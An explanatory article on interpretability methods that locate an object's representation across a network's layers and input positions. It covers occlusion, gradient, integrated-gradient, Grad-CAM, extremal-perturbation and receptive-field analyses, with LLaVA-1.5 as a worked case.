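# How interpretability methods map where a neural network encodes an object, by layer and input position

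## What it means to map an object onto layers and positions

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work involves finding where the network represents something from the outside world. If the input is a photograph of a dog, the dog is an external object, meaning that it exists outside the network and reaches it only through the pixels. Between those pixels and an answer such as "a dog on a lawn", some of the network's internal values come to depend on the dog, and researchers want to know which ones and at what stage.

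Researchers often draw where a network encodes an object, such as a dog in a picture, as a map with network depth on one axis and input position on the other. The colour of each cell shows how strongly the network encodes the dog there. Four families of methods produce such maps: altering the dog and recording what changes, moving it across the picture, training a small model to read it out of the network's internal values, and copying internal values from one run of the network into another. These methods can give different maps of the same dog in the same network because each measures a different sense of "encoded here".

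### Layers and positions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, each layer is a grid of units. Each unit computes its value from a small window of the grid below, often three units by three, using the same weights as every other unit. A unit near the left edge of the grid therefore responds to the left side of the image. Many of these networks also shrink the grid in later layers, which preserves the spatial layout but makes positions coarser. After two halvings, for example, a 336-pixel-wide image becomes a grid 84 units wide, in which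 each unit corresponds to a square of four pixels by four. The region that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, is larger than that square.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on a sequence of tokens. For text, a token is a word or part of one. For an image, the network cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the activation at layer l and position i as a running sum:

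h(l, i) = h(l − 1, i) + a(l, i) + f(l, i)

Here a(l, i) is what a step called attention adds, and f(l, i) is what a further step adds using only the values already at position i. Each layer adds what it computes for position 226 to the vector already there, so the position keeps its number from layer to layer. But the vector at position 226 may no longer contain information about the patch that started there.

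Attention is the only step that carries information between positions. For each position i, the network computes a score against every position j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. An image encoder, a transformer that turns a picture into vectors, places no restriction on the scores, so any patch can affect any other within a single layer. A convolutional network would need many layers of small windows to carry information across the picture.

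A language model that generates text from left to right restricts which positions each slot can draw on. When computing slot i, it adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before turning scores into weights, which makes those weights exactly zero. This is called the causal mask, and it applies in every layer. Slot i at layer 1 therefore depends only on inputs 1 to i. Slot i at layer 2 depends only on layer-1 slots that obey the same limit, so the limit holds there and in every later layer.

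### From picture to answer in a vision-language model

A vision-language model joins the two kinds of transformer. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, has an image encoder called CLIP, a small connecting network (the connector), and a language model called Vicuna. In the version with seven billion parameters (7B), the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The connector takes the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer and converts each patch's vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the size the language model uses, according to *OnceSelect* (2026). The converted vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model's sequence alongside the words of the prompt, although they match no word in its vocabulary.

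The input is usually a system message, then the visual tokens, then the question, an order that *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes as typical for training. Because a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, the activations at the visual tokens are the same whatever the question is. If two questions about the same photograph lead to different processing, the difference must occur at the question's tokens or after them.

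Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked this by comparing patch activations with those for the image alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the shortfall to the system message that precedes the image. With the question first, the average was 0.86 overall and 0.62 in the most affected patches. Not every model works properly with the question first. Abhinandan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B then answers "Yes" to everything on three benchmarks, although the original LLaVA was trained with the two orders mixed at random (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*).

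*Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) points out that the causal mask also applies among the visual tokens in the LLaVA models. A picture has no natural reading order, but inside the language model the patches in the top row cannot receive information from the rows below. Any information they hold about an object lower in the picture comes from the vision encoder.

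### One object on a 24 by 24 grid

LLaVA-1.5 pads a photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 pixels a side. Neo and colleagues instead describe cropping it to a square, which would place the same object at different coordinates. The encoder divides the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels a side, and turns each of the 576 patches into one visual token. If rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, the patch in row r and column c becomes visual token number 24 × (r − 1) + c. Over the language model's 32 layers, the map has 576 × 32 = 18,432 cells. Some researchers, including Neo and colleagues, count 33 layers for this model, most likely because they include the visual tokens before any layer has acted on them.

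If a dog fills a square 84 pixels on a side in the exact centre of the image, aligned with the grid, it covers rows 10 to 15 and columns 10 to 15. It therefore has 36 object tokens, about 6% of the total, and 1,152 of the map's cells. These tokens form a single block in the image, but the sequence separates their rows. The dog's top row is tokens 226 to 231 and its next row is tokens 250 to 255, with 18 background tokens between them.

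Moving the dog 14 pixels to the right shifts it by one column. Six tokens in column 10 no longer cover the dog, six in column 16 now do, and the other thirty still do, though each now covers a different part of it. If the dog moves only 7 pixels, it overlaps seven columns. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) counts every token that overlaps the object by at least one pixel. Under that rule, the number of object tokens rises to 42, although the dog is the same size.

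Because of the causal mask, a token's position can sometimes help show how information about the object reached it. Suppose that removing the dog changes the activation at token 100, in row 5, well above the dog. Inside the language model, token 100 can draw only on the system message and tokens 1 to 100, none of which covers any part of the dog, so the change must have come through the encoder. A change at token 400, in row 17, could have come through the encoder or from earlier tokens inside the language model.

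A researcher can always label a cell "row 12, column 12", but the activation there may contain little information about that position. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict each token's row and column from its activation alone. The classifiers succeeded in the encoder's early layers and largely failed by its last ones. In the language model, accuracy began low, rose quickly, and peaked around layer 12 of the 7B version.

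LLaVA-1.5 is old by 2026 standards, but it is useful for this work because each patch becomes one token, which is not true of many newer models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes how Qwen3-VL merges blocks of four 16-pixel patches before they reach the language model. One token therefore covers a square 32 pixels wide, and a 14-pixel move is less than half a token's width. InternVL-3.5 also merges patches, and it processes a small version of the whole picture together with enlarged tiles of it, so a single dog has object tokens in at least two places in the sequence.

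To display one layer, researchers arrange its 576 values in a 24 by 24 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) enlarges the grid with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. The smooth contours in such pictures come from this blending, since each patch has only one value.

### Four meanings of "encoded here"

Each cell in the example holds 4,096 numbers, and the whole map holds about 75 million. A heatmap shows only one number per cell, so researchers have to decide what that number measures.

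One way to decide where a network encodes an object is to alter the object. For example, a researcher can compare two images that differ only in the dog, such as the original and a copy with lawn painted over the dog. By this test, the dog is encoded at layer l and position i if the activation h(l, i) differs between the two images. An influence map reverses the procedure. The researcher picks a single response, alters each input position in turn, and records how much the response changes.

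Moving the object tests whether h(l, i) changes when the dog shifts by a known distance but is otherwise the same. If a cell changes, it depends on where the dog is. If the pattern that was in column 12 appears in column 13 after a shift of one column, the activations move with the dog across the grid.

A researcher can instead try to read the dog from the cell with a probe, a small model trained to predict from h(l, i) whether an image contains a dog. The dog is encoded in the cell if the probe predicts well on images it was not trained on. This is a claim about a collection of images, whereas altering and moving need only a pair.

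The remaining option is to replace the activation, let the later layers run, and see whether the answer changes. The replacement may be an uninformative value (ablation) or a value copied from another run (activation patching). Altering, moving and reading all test what reaches the cell, while replacing tests what the rest of the network does with it. A cell can easily do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

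For example, an invented network with five cells, each holding one number, detects whether a photograph contains a dog. It multiplies cell A by cell B and outputs yes if the product is 1. The other three cells don't affect the output. The test photograph shows a dog on a lawn. Altering means painting lawn over the dog, moving means shifting by one column, and replacing means setting the cell to zero. In the photographs used to train and test the probe, every dog happens to stand on grass, and no photograph without a dog contains grass.

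| Cell and its value | Changes if the dog is altered | Changes if the dog moves | Probe can read the dog | Replacing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 if there is a dog anywhere, otherwise 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B: always 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| C: a copy of A | yes | no | yes | no |
| D: column of the dog's left edge, 0 if no dog | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E: 1 if there is grass, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes | no |

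A probe on cell C would score perfectly, but C has no effect on the answer. Cell E passes the reading test only because of the photographs used, and would fail on a photograph of a dog on a sofa. Cell B shows that the result of a replacement test depends on the replacement value. B always holds a 1, so it contains no information about the image. Setting it to zero changes a yes to a no, but copying its value from a photograph without a dog replaces a 1 with a 1 and leaves the answer unchanged.

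Real networks contain cells that resemble C. Neo and colleagues gave a model a picture of several apples and applied the logit lens, which runs a language model's output layer on an intermediate activation to see which words score highest. For some background tokens, the lens produced numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Ablating those tokens did not change the model's description of the picture.

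### Two senses of "gradient"

In mathematics, a gradient is a derivative, which for a network measures how a very small change at each input position affects a chosen response. People also use "gradient" to describe influence fading across a map, for example from strong on the dog to weak three patches away, or from strong to weak over ten layers. "Influence gradient" is a clearer name for this fading. It is a slope in the finished map, measured per patch or per layer, and any kind of map can have one, including a map of derivatives.

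The derivative can differ greatly from the effect of removing something, as a second invented example shows. Each of the dog's 36 patches supplies one unit of evidence, and the response is the total divided by ten, capped at 1. The full dog supplies 36 units, so the response is 1, and a tiny change to any one patch leaves it there. The gradient is therefore zero at every patch of the dog, yet painting over the whole dog lowers the response from 1 to 0. An influence map made by removing larger and larger parts of the dog would show no effect until fewer than ten patches were left.

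### Where the methods part

Researchers who make these maps disagree about whether a heatmap describes the network or mainly reflects choices in the procedure that produced it, such as replacement values, patch sizes and smoothing. They also disagree about whether information about an object stays at the object's own tokens through the layers or moves to other positions, such as the background or the words of the question, and about whether the network uses the information that a probe can read out.

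## The case for altering the input and recording the response

These methods alter the picture and check whether a chosen value in the network changes. That value can be a class score or the activation of a single unit or a whole layer. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) calls these input modification methods, because they treat everything between the picture and the chosen value as a black box.

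A network's weights determine how it responds to every picture, but different weights can compute the same function. For example, many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If someone doubles a ReLU's bias and all its incoming weights, and halves all its outgoing weights, the network still gives the same answer for every picture. Yet the unit would move up in a ranking of units by the size of their incoming weights. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) sets out a requirement, called implementation invariance, that a method should give identical results for any two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. A method that only alters inputs and compares outputs meets this requirement automatically.

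The argument is weaker for maps of the inside of a network. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its measured response to the dog but leaves the network's output unchanged. Raw changes in two units or layers are therefore hard to compare. Dividing each unit's change by its typical activation removes this scaling problem.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) give another reason to prefer altering the input. They argue that most methods for crediting an output to parts of the input don't first define what makes a region important. Researchers produce the map and then check whether it matches the objects in the picture. If the map instead records how far the response falls when a region is removed, its colours have a defined meaning from the start.

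### Hiding one square at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier finds the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network again at each stop, and recorded the probability of the correct class. This procedure is known as occlusion. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the score for the square at stop i as

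R(i) = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m(i)))

In this formula, x is the picture, f is the watched value, and m(i) is a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 outside it. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the second term is the response when the square's pixels are set to zero. A zero pixel is grey rather than black in a network like Zeiler and Fergus's, which subtracts the average training image from every picture. A positive score means the response fell when the square covered that region, and a negative score means it rose.

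In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top answer became "tennis ball". The top answer stayed "pomeranian" for most other positions of the square, so the classifier was using the dog in this picture. Zeiler and Fergus showed three pictures of this kind, which is too few to establish how often classifiers rely on the object.

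The computing time depends on the stride, the distance the square moves between stops. Samek and colleagues used squares of 32 pixels and a stride of 16. On a picture 224 pixels wide, that gives 13 stops in each direction and 169 in all, so one map takes 170 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered picture. A stride of 8 gives 625 stops, and a stride of 1 gives 37,249. At a stride of 16, their computer made 2.4 maps a second for VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that some methods of this kind take hours for a single image.

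The size of the square affects the map. In the earlier example of the capped response, each of the dog's 36 patches adds 0.1 up to a limit of 1, so a square the size of one patch never lowers the response and the map is blank. A square as large as the dog, moved one patch at a time, lowers the response from 1 to 0 when it covers the dog exactly. If the square is one patch too far left, right, up or down, six of the dog's patches show and the response falls by 0.4. At every other position, at least eleven patches show and the response stays at 1. Only five of the map's 361 positions are coloured, and they form a small plus sign.

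If the square is eight patches wide, the plus sign becomes a blob of 21 stops, even though the dog and the network have not changed. Ancona and colleagues found that the map for a real classifier also depended on the square's size, and that it concentrated on the main subject only when they used larger squares.

### Watching a unit inside the network

In the formula, f can be a value from inside the network instead of its answer. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activation of one channel in layer 5, the last convolutional layer of their network. A channel is the grid of values that one learned filter produces across all positions. Zeiler and Fergus chose the channel that responded most strongly to the unaltered picture.

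For the pomeranian, the channel's activation and the class probability both dropped when the square covered the face. In a photograph of a car, the channel depended mostly on text on the bodywork, while the classifier depended mostly on the wheel. In a third picture, which contained people and a dog, the channel depended mostly on the faces, while the classifier relied on the dog. The maps differ because the classifier combines many channels, and the strongest one need not matter most to the answer. Readers therefore need to know which value an influence map measures in order to interpret it.

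Recording many internal values requires no extra runs, since every run computes all the layers. For LLaVA-1.5, hiding each of the 576 patches in turn takes 577 runs, including one with the image intact. If the researcher saves every activation at the visual tokens, those runs give the influence of each patch on 18,432 cells (576 token positions in each of 32 layers), or about 10.6 million patch-cell pairs. The researcher can measure each influence as the length of the difference between the cell's activation vectors with and without the patch hidden.

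Pairs of altered inputs and recorded responses give an influence map for every cell, which researchers also use to measure receptive fields. Mapping which layers and positions a single change affects takes only two runs, one with a dog visible and one with it hidden.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the direction of the change in a layer's activations to test whether their network treats the same body part alike in different photographs. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part in each, and subtracted the layer's altered activations from the original ones. They counted how often the signs of these differences disagreed between pictures, so a low score means masking had a consistent effect. In layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. In layer 7 the three face parts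 scored 0.068 or 0.069 and random parts scored 0.073, a difference well within the reported spread. Five dogs are thin evidence, but the results suggest that layer 5 represents an eye in roughly the same way from one dog to the next.

Every method that hides part of an image must put something in its place, and units may respond to whatever is put there. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared units in two image classifiers with neurons in a visual area of the brain as an occluder covered more and more of a shape. The units' responses fell much faster than the neurons' did. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, because in the brain experiment the shape appeared after the occluder, which made the two easier to tell apart. Blurring the occluder to imitate motion reduced the fall in the network's responses. According to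 Grün and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues filled the occluding square with random pixel values because the edges of a plain grey square might themselves excite a network.

### When two parts of the object do the same job

Suppose a unit computes a = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is evidence from the dog's left eye and x₂ is evidence from its right eye. Both equal 1, so a = 1. Hiding either eye alone sets its input to 0 but leaves a = 1, and a falls to 0 only when both eyes are hidden. Occlusion of one eye at a time therefore gives each eye a score of 0, although the unit depends on nothing else.

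The opposite happens if the unit computes the minimum and so responds only when both eyes are visible. Hiding either eye then removes the whole response, so the two scores add up to twice the original response.

| Response at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Drop when x₁ is hidden | Drop when x₂ is hidden | Drop when both are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: either eye is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum: both eyes are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
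| Average: each eye adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The separate drops add up to the joint drop only in the last row. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for occlusion and four other methods. With each method, the scores in every group of inputs add up to the drop from removing that group if and only if the network behaves linearly. A single score per input cannot show which inputs can substitute for each other.

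A blank region on an occlusion map is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use what is there. A large drop is better evidence of dependence, though the occluder itself may cause some of it. Larger squares reveal some redundancy, but only between neighbouring parts. Testing every group isn't practical, since 576 patches form 2^576 groups.

### Gradients

A derivative gives the effect of a very small alteration at every pixel at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular picture x₀ a linear function approximates it:

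f(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

The map shows the size of w at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values. Computing it takes a single backward pass, which calculates derivatives from the watched value back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the watched value can be the activity of a unit in any layer.

They tested whether such maps find objects by entering a localisation contest. From each map they took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of background. They then used colour to assign the remaining pixels, because the map may pick out only an object's most distinctive part. The resulting boxes had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on class labels, without any boxes, so its gradients did carry a good deal of information about where objects were.

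A gradient map shows only how the output responds to small changes in each part of the input, whereas an occlusion map shows how much the output changes when each part is removed. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a savings model in which the final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. Yet removing the first investment would reduce the final capital by $105,000, while removing the second would reduce it by $10,000.

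Gradients can also be noisy. When Samek and colleagues ran VGG-16 on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score itself. In ReLU networks, the number of places where the gradient jumps can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, so two nearly identical photographs may give visibly different maps.

Saturation is a separate weakness of gradients, and it is why the gradient in the capped example was zero at every patch of the dog. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the response is 1 but the gradient is 0.

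### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and moves in a straight line to the real picture x, so that the photograph gradually fades in. The score for pixel i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

For the flat function above, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Occlusion with zero gives the same score, since f(2) − f(0) = 1.

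The exact scores for all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. One can check whether that is enough by comparing the total of the scores with f(x) − f(x′). In the capped dog example, the response stops rising when the picture has faded in by about 28%, and each of the 36 patches should receive 1/36. Sampling the path at 20 evenly spaced points gives a total of 1.08 instead of 1, and 300 points give 0.996.

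Integrating the gradient doesn't always reduce its noise. Samek and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has no bias terms, its gradient is constant along the path from zero to the picture. The integral then equals the ordinary gradient at the picture, so it is just as noisy. They therefore started their paths at several random points near zero and averaged the results.

Redundant parts also remain a problem. When two interchangeable eyes have equally strong evidence, any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each eye one half, whether the unit computes the maximum, the minimum or the average. Its map is therefore the same for all three units in the table. If the right eye's evidence is 0.9 instead of 1, the left eye's evidence is larger along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives the left eye all the credit for the maximum. Sundararajan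 and colleagues discuss a similar case, the minimum of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits only the first input, while a rule that averages over every order of adding the inputs credits each with one half. They concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

They nevertheless defended integrated gradients by arguing that it is the only method of its kind to satisfy a list of reasonable principles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to some of these uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four corrected versions of the claims, each with its own set of principles, so the case for the method now depends on which set one accepts.

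For mapping layers, the most useful extension appears in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which carries integrated gradients to the activations of an intermediate layer. As the picture fades in, each activation h moves from its baseline value to its final value. The method credits every small movement with the derivative of the response at that moment:

IG(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

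If every path from the picture to the response passes through a layer, that layer's scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The total is the same for every such layer, so the scores of a cell in layer 5 and a cell in layer 20 are on the same scale, unlike raw differences in activation. An activation gets a nonzero score only if changing the picture changes it and it affects the response, two effects that the earlier table of cells showed separately.

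### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at one chosen layer, usually late in a convolutional network. It grew out of a simpler method, the class activation map, which Grün and colleagues describe as a sum of the layer's channels, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class. That method only works in networks with a particular final stage. Grad-CAM replaces the connecting weight with an average gradient, which any convolutional layer can supply. If A(k, i) is the activation of channel k at position i, and the layer has Z positions, then

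α(k) = (1/Z) × Σᵢ ∂f/∂A(k, i)

map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ α(k) × A(k, i) )

The first line estimates how much the response rises when channel k becomes more active anywhere in the picture. The second line uses these estimates as weights to sum the channels at each position, and keeps only positive totals. Averaging over positions removes much of the gradient's noise, and the method still needs only one backward pass.

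The maps are good at locating objects. Fong and colleagues measured how often a map's brightest point lay inside the object, using ResNet-50 and photographs from a standard collection. Grad-CAM scored 90.4%, the plain gradient 72.3%, and choosing the centre of the picture 69.6%. Showing that the maps are faithful to the network requires different tests.

A bright cell in a Grad-CAM map marks a position in the layer, which may not correspond to the part of the photograph that produced the activation. A unit late in the network can have a receptive field covering most of the image, so the activation at a bright cell above a dog's head may come from the dog's body.

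*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) still uses a later variant of the method, Grad-CAM++, applying it to chosen layers of image classifiers that are given pictures of partly hidden objects. Each heatmap describes only one picture, so the study turns the maps into percentages that it can compute for an entire dataset. One is the share of a map's total activation that falls on the occluder. Two others compare the pixels that are bright with and without the occluder. If 100 pixels are bright without it, 80 are bright with it, and 60 are bright in both cases, then 60% of the original bright pixels remain bright, and 75% of the pixels that are bright with the occluder were also bright without it. These percentages can show activation shifting onto the occluder, which a few hand-picked heatmaps might miss.

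### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

Occlusion tests squares that the researcher has chosen. Fong and colleagues let an optimiser look for the region instead. A mask m assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blurs it fully. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi searched for a mask with a high response, a small area and a smooth outline all at once, and combined the three goals with adjustable weights. Different weights gave different masks, with no clear way to choose between them. The newer method fixes the area in advance:

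m(a) = the smooth mask that gives the highest f(m ⊗ x) while keeping a fraction a of the picture

a* = the smallest a for which f(m(a) ⊗ x) ≥ f₀

Here ⊗ means applying the mask's blur, and f₀ is the target response, set to the network's response to the untouched picture. The mask m(a*) is called an extremal perturbation. If the search has succeeded, no smaller smooth mask reaches the target, so a single mask rules out a whole family of smaller ones. The smoothness rule keeps the optimiser away from scattered patterns that change the network's response without removing anything a person would recognise.

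The search takes a lot of computation. Fong and colleagues tried six areas between 5% and 80% of the picture, with 1,600 optimisation steps for each, or 9,600 per photograph. A distinctive part, such as a dog's nose, was often enough for the full response. In one example, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. In 98.45% of the photographs they tested, enlarging the mask up to the area a* never lowered the response, so evidence mostly accumulated as more of the picture was shown.

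A sufficient region can be much smaller than everything the network responds to. In the capped example, any ten of the dog's 36 patches give the full response, so the smallest mask covers just over a quarter of the dog, and many different masks work equally well. If either of two eyes is enough, the mask keeps one arbitrarily. The method can also search for the region whose removal lowers the response most, which would have to include both eyes. Running both searches on one picture can therefore reveal redundancy that hiding squares one at a time would miss.

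Fong and colleagues also applied masks to intermediate activations in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. The layer they used has 528 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions. They multiplied each whole channel by one mask value and optimised the mask to find the fewest channels that preserved the class score. For one photograph, 25 channels were enough. They then added up the remaining channels at each position to produce a heatmap for that layer.

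This extension is as much a form of ablation as of occlusion, because the mask acts on the layer's output. The masks remove a channel at every position at once, so the heatmap is bright where the remaining channels are active. To find out which positions the later layers depend on, a researcher would have to mask positions instead of channels.

### How far a change spreads

In *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation*, Oberweger, Rad and Lepetit (2018) studied networks that work out an object's position and orientation from a photograph. These networks often failed when something partly covered the object. To see why, the researchers placed a striped triangle over part of a picture of a toy cat and compared the activations at each layer with and without the triangle.

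In an ordinary convolutional network, more than 20% of the activations changed in the last feature map, the final layer that still has a grid of positions. Beyond the first fully connected layer, where every unit takes input from every position, more than 45% changed. All of the network's predictions were wrong, even for parts of the cat that were still visible. In a Convolutional Pose Machine, which keeps its grid to the end and outputs heatmaps, more than 29% of the last feature map changed, but the changes stayed closer to the triangle, and some predictions for visible parts were still correct.

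Oberweger and colleagues attribute the spread to receptive fields, which grow from layer to layer, so a later unit's field is more likely to include the triangle. Training on partly covered objects didn't prevent the spread. To limit it, they trained a network on patches 32 pixels wide, one at a time, and averaged its predictions, so the triangle could affect only the predictions from patches that overlapped it. On a dataset of heavily covered objects, the new method placed the object within five pixels in 43.1% of frames on average, against 23.1% for the Convolutional Pose Machine. The two networks differ in other ways, so the smaller receptive fields may not account for the whole improvement.

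The percentages need careful interpretation because they come from one picture of one object and depend on how large a difference counts as a change. The triangle both hid part of the cat and added a striped shape, so a changed activation could be a response to either.

A changed activation proves that something about the altered region reaches that cell, but it doesn't show that the cell stores a description of the cat. Suppose that a layer subtracts the average of all its activations from each of them. Covering the cat changes the average, which shifts every cell in the layer by the same small amount, including cells in the far corner of the background. A map of changed cells would be coloured from edge to edge, but the background cells would reflect only the change in the average, which doesn't reveal where the cat was or which way it faced.

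The size of a unit's change also doesn't show what the unit encodes or whether the prediction depends on it. A unit that detects stripes could change a great deal when the triangle appears, yet hold no information about cats. If the cat's head is still visible, a unit that encodes its angle could change very little even though the prediction depends on that unit. To find out whether a cell responds to a particular property of the object, the experimenter has to vary only that property.

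## The case for moving the object and tracking the response

Position is the easiest property of an object to vary while leaving the object unchanged. A researcher can move a dog across the picture and plot a unit's activation at each position. The plot shows where the dog must be for the unit to respond and how quickly the response fades as the dog moves away. If the plot is flat, the unit may still respond to dogs, but its activation carries no information about where they are.

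This approach comes from the physiology of vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while moving spots and bars of light across the animals' field of view. Each cell responded only to light within a limited region, its receptive field. Cells they called simple responded to a bar at a particular angle in a particular place, while cells they called complex responded to such a bar anywhere within a somewhat larger region.

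Units in convolutional networks also have local connections, and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, as Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets point out in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025). According to *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), the layers around the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, best predict activity in the primary visual cortex, including that of many complex cells. A network is also easier to study than a cat, because a researcher can record every unit at once and move the object by exactly one pixel.

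### Invariance and equivariance

When the object moves, a layer's activations can stay the same or move with it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, defines the two cases as follows, where x is the picture and F(x) is a layer's grid of activations, enlarged to the picture's size:

Invariance: F(shift(x)) = F(x)

Equivariance: F(shift(x)) = shift(F(x))

In the earlier example of five cells, cell A is invariant. Cell D, the column of the dog's left edge, is a single number with no grid to move across. It still fits the broader definition in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026), which requires only that changing the input changes the output predictably.

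A network can use equivariant layers to produce an invariant answer. Suppose a layer holds a 1 at the dog's nose and 0 everywhere else. The 1 moves with the dog, but the sum over all positions is always 1. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that this sum stays the same for any layer whose activations shift exactly with the picture. An invariant output is therefore no evidence that the earlier layers have lost the object's position.

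Researchers need to move the object because real layers are not exactly equivariant. If they were, each unit's response would depend only on its distance and direction from the dog, so the responses of a row of units to one dog, read in reverse order, would give one unit's response to the dog at each place in the row.

### Theoretical receptive fields

In a convolutional network, the design alone determines which pixels can affect a unit. If layer l has windows k(l) units wide, and its windows start s(l) units apart (the stride), then the width of the receptive field in pixels is

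r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l − 1), with r(0) = 1

If three layers each have windows three units wide and a stride of 1, their receptive fields have widths of 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 2 = 5 and 5 + 2 = 7. With a stride of 2 in every layer, neighbouring units in the later layers are further apart in the picture, so the widths are 3, 7 and 15.

This width is the theoretical receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) calls it the "effective receptive field", but most later work uses that name for something smaller. The calculation is not very informative for a vision transformer, because attention lets every patch affect every other patch from the first layer.

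### Measured receptive fields

A pixel inside the theoretical receptive field may have almost no effect on a unit's activation. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured the part of the field that matters in two networks of the same design, one trained to classify scenes and the other to classify objects. For each unit, the researchers took the pictures that activated it most strongly. They moved an occluder 11 pixels wide over each picture in steps of 3 pixels, producing about 5,000 altered copies, and mapped how much the unit's activation changed at each position. They then centred the maps on the unit's location and averaged them. The result is the same kind of plot that Hubel and Wiesel made, although this method moves an occluder rather than an object.

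The table gives the widths in pixels for the scene network. Layers whose names begin with "pool" are pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

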